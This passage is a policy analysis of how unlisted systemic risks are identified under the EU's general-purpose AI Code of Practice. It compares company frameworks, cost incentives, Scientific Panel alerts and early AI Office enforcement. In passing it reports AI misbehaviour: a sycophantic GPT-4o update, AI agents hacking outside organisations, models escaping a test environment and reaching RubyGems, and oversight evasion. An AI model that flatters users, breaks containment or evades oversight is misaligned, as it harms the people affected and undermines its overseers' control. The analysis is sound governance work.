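OpenAI's voluntary framework has stricter conditions than the Code. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the Future of Life Institute reports. To be tracked, a risk must involve severe harm and be plausible, measurable, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The last condition would exclude a harm that grew slowly and could still be repaired. The Code treats speed and irreversibility only as supporting evidence and does not require a risk to be measurable.

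OpenAI is entitled to focus its voluntary policy on the worst dangers, but it would be a problem if its staff used the same criteria to decide which risks to look for under the Code. OpenAI states that the two documents "together describe" its practices, but it does not explain how it would handle a candidate risk that met the Act's definition and not OpenAI's.

### What only the AI Office can see

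A company may have identified an unlisted risk without the public knowing, because its Model Reports are confidential. Outsiders also can't see how many candidate risks a company compiled or how it interpreted the specificity test when it rejected them.

The absence of a fifth category is most informative in OpenAI's case. The company presents its document as a summary of its EU Framework and writes that it "currently addresses the following systemic risk categories", then lists the four specified ones. If OpenAI had adopted a fifth category for all its models by May 2026, the document would probably include it. A risk specific to one model could still appear only in that model's report.

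Public reports on individual models show how a company assesses the risks it has chosen, but usually not which other risks it considered as possible systemic risks or why it rejected them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers the areas already listed in the framework and an exploratory approach to misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and OpenAI publishes system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards.

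### Why it is cheaper not to find a risk

A signatory that identifies an unlisted risk must assess it fully, which may delay a release. A competitor that has not identified the same risk can release a similar model without that delay.

In a hypothetical case, a company with €10 billion in yearly revenue suspects that its model encourages gambling. A full assessment would cost €2 million and carry a 10% chance of delaying the release by a month, which would cost another €50 million. The expected cost is therefore €7 million. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so this company could be fined up to €300 million. If the company considers only these sums, staying silent about the risk is cheaper unless the chance of receiving the maximum fine exceeds about 2.3%.

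Few companies would openly weigh the expense of identifying an additional risk against the chance of a fine. But an employee who proposes one has to justify spending money now to avoid a penalty that may never come. The AI Office can only fine the company if it notices that the risk was left out.

California's law may add to the problem. Stelling and colleagues note that it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own published framework. A company that names a new risk and promises to test for it could therefore be fined if it doesn't. This encourages companies to list few risks and use phrases such as "may consider", especially when they write one document for both California and the EU.

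Several pressures work in the other direction:

- **Documentation.** An empty record of the search would be hard to defend if the risk later caused harm, particularly if the AI Office asked to see it.
- **Liability.** Evidence that a company ignored warnings could help people who sue it. The effect is mixed, however, because a detailed assessment of a danger also proves that the company knew about it.
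- **Reputation.** Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators.
- **Fines.** A company with €100 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to €3 billion, so even a small chance of the maximum would matter.

Reputation puts limited pressure on companies when the relevant reports are confidential, and it doesn't seem to affect every company equally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last and xAI seventh, down from fourth, although both had signed the safety chapter.

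Companies can also interpret unclear commitments in their own favour. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over whether OpenAI should have applied safeguards against misalignment to one of its models. OpenAI said the wording of its voluntary framework was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods. Two outside critics found the wording clear. No independent body could settle the dispute before the model's release. Companies could argue over the Code's specificity test in a similar way, although the AI Office can now challenge their conclusions.

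### The objection from legal uncertainty

Meta cited legal uncertainty when it refused to sign the Code in 2025. This objection has some merit for unlisted risks. A company can check whether it has tested for cyber offence, but it can't be sure it has considered every danger an official might later think it should have found. It may also identify a risk in good faith under one reading of "specific" while its competitors use another.

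Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, support part of this complaint. They reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and found detailed structural requirements for risk assessment but too little practical guidance on how to carry them out. They also seem to misread the Code's "trigger points" as computing thresholds that bring legal duties into force. OpenAI uses the term for moments when a company runs lighter tests, such as the release of an updated model.

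A closed list would be more predictable. Companies would know what to test for, and regulators could compare the results. In its 2026 proposal for American legislation, Anthropic asks for protection against "overbroad discretion" and identifies four categories of catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists them as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control and AI that automates its own research.

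Anthropic treats automated research as a separate risk category, which the Code does not, and omits harmful manipulation, which the Code requires. A list of systemic risks set in law would depend heavily on who wrote it and when. Legislators would have to amend it whenever a new danger appeared, and AI companies can release several models in the time that takes.

Companies that refuse to sign the Code still face this uncertainty, because Article 55 applies to them too. They must work out for themselves what counts as a sufficient search.

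The duty is also easier to meet if regulators judge how a company searches for risks rather than what it finds. The company could show which sources it examined, which candidate risks it compiled and why it rejected each one. Failing to predict a harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen would then not be a breach. The Temu decision under the Digital Services Act supports this approach, because the Commission objected to how Temu had searched. Regulators would still need to publish examples of adequate searches, or companies would have to learn the standard from the first fines.

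### How outsiders rate the search

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies did worst on finding unknown risks, where all 12 scored between 0% and 10%. None described an explicit process for discovering new categories of risk. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 mentioned that testing might reveal new risks, and the chip maker Nvidia wrote that it might test for "emerging risks".

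Scores for risk identification as a whole were somewhat higher. OpenAI scored 32%, Anthropic 26%, Google and xAI 22% each, Amazon 11% and Microsoft 7%. A company that adopted the group's best practices would have scored 47%. The companies were therefore unusually weak at finding new risks, even by the industry's own standards. By contrast, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford study of a draft of the Code, found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures it examined.

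These scores measure written commitments, so a company with a good but unpublished process would score badly. They also predate OpenAI's 2026 document and Anthropic's current policy. Stelling and colleagues may have been too strict with Meta, which refused to sign the Code. In one of the clearest descriptions of a search for unknown risks, the Future of Life Institute says Meta holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, then designs new assessments if they find any.

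The Institute also credits Google for promising to look for other areas of risk, while Stelling and colleagues consider the commitment too weak to score above 10%. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a process. Google promises to search but doesn't specify who will do the work, how often, or what would make them add a new risk.

Google's April 2026 update made its steps clearer but did not resolve this. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, welcomes the new structure but criticises Google for relying on internal judgement and suggests that it should better justify its choice of capability levels. OpenAI has since ranked first for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's summer index because of its broader set of tests and more varied outside testing, but neither necessarily means that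 OpenAI looks for risks beyond its existing categories.

### Methods for finding unknown risks

Stelling and colleagues looked for open-ended red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing without a fixed list of failures. A company might ask nurses, teachers or debt advisers to use a new model for a week and report anything that worries them. These users may recognise a danger that engineers would miss.

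This works only if somebody follows up on the results. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some expert testers were uneasy about it. A rule treating every unexplained concern as a candidate risk would have made theirs harder to ignore. Stelling and colleagues found no company that clearly committed to using such findings to revise its models of how harm occurs, and none scored above 10% on this point.

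Small tests also miss rare failures. If a model behaves dangerously in one of every 10,000 conversations, a test of 500 conversations has only about a 5% chance of including at least one case. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 10,000 cases daily. Software that only flags known problems will not find unfamiliar ones, so companies also need to search for new patterns after release in complaints, incident reports and samples of conversations.

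Structured hazard analysis starts from what a product is supposed to do. In hazard and operability studies, a method from the chemical industry, a team applies guide words such as "more", "late" and "other than" to each step of a process to identify ways it could depart from the plan. The team then asks what could cause each departure and what would follow.

Suppose a company plans to let its model phone businesses and book appointments for users. Under "more", the team imagines 50,000 models calling doctors' surgeries at eight o'clock every morning, so that patients without AI can't get through. Under "late", a model cancels an appointment after the doctor has turned other patients away. Under "other than", the model repeatedly calls a private person whose number once belonged to a shop. The first could become a systemic risk, and the team has identified it before any incident.

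The method is easier to apply to a feature like this than to a general-purpose model, which has no complete list of intended uses. It also depends on the team's imagination. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed describes using such an analysis to discover new risks, so signatories have published no results that show how well it works.

A company could search for new risks more systematically by combining the Code's lists of model capabilities, propensities and affordances (the circumstances of a model's use). The speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* calls these lists "pretty state-of-the-art". Taking one item from each list gives 1,820 combinations, since there are 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 affordances. Software could write a short scenario for each combination, and experts could examine the most plausible ones. Many scenarios would be useless,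 but the company would have a record of which combinations it had considered.

Signatories can't rely indefinitely on the lack of an established method for finding new risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. If one company showed that a particular search reliably found new dangers, the AI Office would have a reason to expect the same from others. Companies now publish so little about their searches that one of them could have such a method without its competitors knowing.

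## How the AI Office and its experts can raise a new risk

Companies have little incentive to name unlisted risks themselves, but the AI Office and its experts can also raise them. The available routes differ greatly in what they oblige a company to do:

| Route | What a company must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel or an initiative the Office endorses | Signatories must take it into account when they compile candidate risks | A signatory can still decide that the risk is not systemic |
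| Qualified alert from the Scientific Panel | Nothing directly | The AI Office decides whether to investigate |
| Formal request for measures | The provider must reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model | The request does not cover other companies' models |
| Guidelines | Signatories have agreed to follow them when they interpret the safety chapter | Guidelines cannot change the Act, and a court may disagree with them |
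| Revised Code | Companies that accept the new version must assess any risk added to the list | Other providers can comply with Article 55 in their own way |

### Information and private discussions

Sending information is the quickest route because it requires no vote, no investigation and no proof that the risk is systemic. The AI Office could send every signatory a two-page notice on the same day. A company that ignored the notice would break its commitments under the Code, even if it had good reasons to reject the risk.

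A notice would have to be specific to be useful. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four specified risks, as an example of the large-scale harm that providers must address. That goes beyond the Code's compulsory list, but a signatory could do little with it because it does not identify which rights are in danger or how a model would threaten them. Fundamental rights are also already one of the five types of risk that signatories have to consider.

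The AI Office can also raise a risk in private. The European Commission says the Office prefers to assess compliance through "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and can use formal powers if these are not enough. An official could use a dialogue to ask why a company had rejected a particular risk, long before there were grounds for a formal case, though competitors and the public would not hear the question.

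### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026 for two years. It lists "emergent systemic risks" among their fields. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, helped draft the Code's safety chapter.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must give the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and the Panel's reasons.

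The first ground does not use the term "systemic risk", so the Panel could arguably send an alert before anyone has settled whether the risk passes the specificity test. That question would still come up later, because the AI Office's strongest powers depend on a systemic risk. But experts could report a serious danger while still unsure how it compares with the dangers of older models.

A simple majority of the Panel's members must vote for an alert, according to Springflod's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, a copy of the detailed rules. With 60 members, that means 31 votes. The Panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a provider, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. A third of the members, or 20, must support the request, and the AI Office may refuse it.

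The Office also has discretion over alerts, because under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers after receiving one. *Recital 163* is firmer, describing alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but it is not binding.

Alerts are also a poor fit for risks that no single model creates, because each alert has to concern a particular model and provider. The Panel could send an alert about a model with a hidden loyalty to a politician. It would have much more trouble sending one about 1,000 town halls gradually replacing their caseworkers with five competing models.

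### From an alert to a binding promise

According to RGPD's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks once it has consulted the AI Board, "in particular" after an alert. So it can also start without one. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of the Panel, to carry out the evaluation. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Office can demand access to the model and even its source code.

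*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request mitigation if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Oddly, the article does not set this condition for the harsher step of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. But any request must be "necessary and appropriate", and a court would presumably expect strong evidence before a company had to withdraw its model. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

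Suppose researchers find that a new model can put names to anonymous hospital records. Given 100 records and access to the internet, it identifies 45 patients, while the best older model identifies two. Twenty Panel members ask for the provider's own test results, which are similar, and 31 vote for an alert. The AI Office has independent experts repeat the test and concludes the concern is serious. The provider then offers to make the model refuse such requests, and the Commission makes that promise binding.

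A month later, a competitor releases a model that identifies 50 patients. The promise does not apply to this company, so the AI Office would have to open a second case. If the Panel had also published its findings, every signatory would have had to consider them when it next compiled candidate risks. When several companies share a danger, published findings may therefore achieve more than an alert, even though they have less legal force.

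### Guidelines and a revised Code

The AI Office could issue guidelines that adopt the increase reading of the specificity test and illustrate it with examples. A non-signatory such as Meta would not have agreed to follow them, but it would at least know how the regulator interprets the law.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8 of the Code, which covers who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risks. It examines the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and includes a checklist for companies.

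A similar report on Commitment 2, which contains the identification procedure, would help more with unlisted risks. It could describe an adequate search and explain how much worse a new model has to be than older ones. Commitment 8's requirement that companies assign "risk ownership" will not fill this gap alone, because a company cannot assign an owner to a risk it has not yet identified.

Adding a risk to the Code's compulsory list would have the broadest effect, because signatories could no longer argue about whether it was systemic. Under Article 56(8), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office must, as appropriate, "encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of the codes of practice", particularly in light of emerging standards. The article sets no deadline for this and does not automatically trigger a review when a new risk appears. The original Code took eight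 months to go from first draft to final text, although adding a single risk could be faster.

Companies would also have to accept the revised version before it applied to them. Christoph reports that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and warns other providers to expect more requests for information. That gives a company some reason to accept a version that adds a risk, but perhaps not enough if the risk came from one of its most profitable products.

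### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). A company can be fined just for refusing to answer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

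Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the questions covered protection against security threats, independent outside testing and monitoring after release. The Commission separately pressed companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions on Article 55, which contains the open-ended duty, but Soares does not list the search for unlisted risks as a subject. The answers on monitoring could still be useful, because signatories have to consider what they learn after release when they next look for risks.

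The AI Office's requests that autumn concerned loss of control, one of the Code's four specified risks. The EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the investigation the first test of the rules. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October and then contributed questions to the requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked both companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessment as a result.

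The special meeting also covered "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI that can then do the same. The Panel is therefore already looking at automated research. The European Commission does not say whether members discussed the pace of progress as a danger in itself or only as a route to loss of control.

The Commission's accounts of the Panel's work up to late November 2026 mention no qualified alert, though the Panel may have sent one confidentially, since the rules provide a secure channel for alerts. At its meeting on 23 November, the Panel discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations and the four specified risks, and grouped "socio-technical risks" with harmful manipulation. Socio-technical risks are usually harms that depend on how people and institutions use a technology, so they could include discrimination or emotional dependence on chatbots. The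 AI Office also invited members to suggest topics. These are promising ways for the Panel to take up unlisted risks, but so far they are only plans.

The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had also hired several outside specialists, including METR, to help regulators recognise signs that models might evade human oversight. A call for tenders on AI safety included a part on evaluating AI agents, according to the European Commission. This work could also help reveal failures that spread between agents, if the evaluators test more than one agent at a time.

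The signatory taskforce, where companies and the AI Office discuss how to carry out the Code, is a less formal channel. Its March 2026 meeting covered risk forecasts and harmful manipulation. CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July the taskforce discussed how information about models' real-world use could support monitoring and risk assessment. Such information matters for unlisted risks because some harms, such as growing isolation among chatbot users, may become visible only after months of use. But taskforce discussions do not oblige a company to change its list.

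People outside the taskforce can also contact the AI Office. Employees can report possible violations through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model have their own channel. The European Commission designed both for reporting breaches of the law, not for warning about new dangers. But an employee could use the whistleblower tool to report that managers had removed a candidate risk from the list without examining it.

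### Staff and access

According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July 2026. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It is unclear whether the two figures overlap.

Either number is small for the task. If ten providers each released four models a year, 36 people would have 40 Model Reports to examine, as well as running tests, handling incidents and questioning companies. Christoph calls the AI Office significantly under-resourced and cites the policy group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Soares that the Office has sufficient legal powers but needs more political backing, resources and technical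 expertise.

The AI Office needs far fewer people to name a risk than to prove that a company has mishandled it. Two or three officials could gather published evidence on emotional dependence and send it to every signatory. The staff shortage therefore explains slow investigations better than it explains the lack of public notices about unlisted risks.

Access to unreleased models is another difficulty, because new capabilities often appear inside a company first. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run, its main initial training, until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that it is unclear how the AI Office can use its powers on models still in testing. The Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market, and an order to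 recall a model would do little if nobody outside the company had it.

### Who should name new risks

The best argument for letting providers lead is that they see new capabilities first. They have the unreleased models, the test results and the data on how people use their products. METR could measure the acceleration of research at Anthropic only because the company gave it access. An official list of new risks could also make companies search less for others, if they treated the list as complete.

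However, companies that see a danger first do not always report it. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on a May 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Critics also complain that the EU learned from a company's blog post about a serious incident involving an AI agent in July 2026. Loss of control is on the compulsory list and comes with explicit reporting duties. Companies will probably be less forthcoming about a danger that nobody has named and that would cost them money to assess.

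Public bodies have less to lose than companies from naming a risk, and they can compare evidence from several companies. Regulators already do this under the Digital Services Act, where their yearly report has included risks that platforms missed. With enough expertise, a public body can also move quickly. According to an analysis by Farrell, summarised in the EU AI Act Newsletter, the UK's AI Security Institute published comprehensive tests of cyber capabilities within six days in response to concerns about Anthropic's Mythos model. The institute depends on companies' goodwill, so Farrell recommends combining that kind of expertise with the EU's legal powers.

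This example only partly supports the case for public leadership, because cyber offence was already a well-known risk. The AI Office and the Panel have not publicly used any of their routes to raise a specific new risk with the signatories. They have mostly followed up incidents involving a risk already on the list. But enforcement began only four months ago and the Panel has existed for only six months, so this may reflect their first priorities more than what they can do.

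On the evidence so far, companies are the best source of information about new dangers but unreliable judges of which ones deserve a costly assessment. The AI Office and the Panel should therefore propose candidate risks themselves and require companies to explain any rejection. They could start with the records of key decisions that signatories already have to keep. Suppose these records showed that two of ten companies had identified emotional dependence as a systemic risk, and the other eight had rejected it because older models cause it too. The AI Office would then know that the companies disagreed about the meaning of "specific", and could publish guidance. If none of the ten had considered the risk at all, it could send them the evidence.
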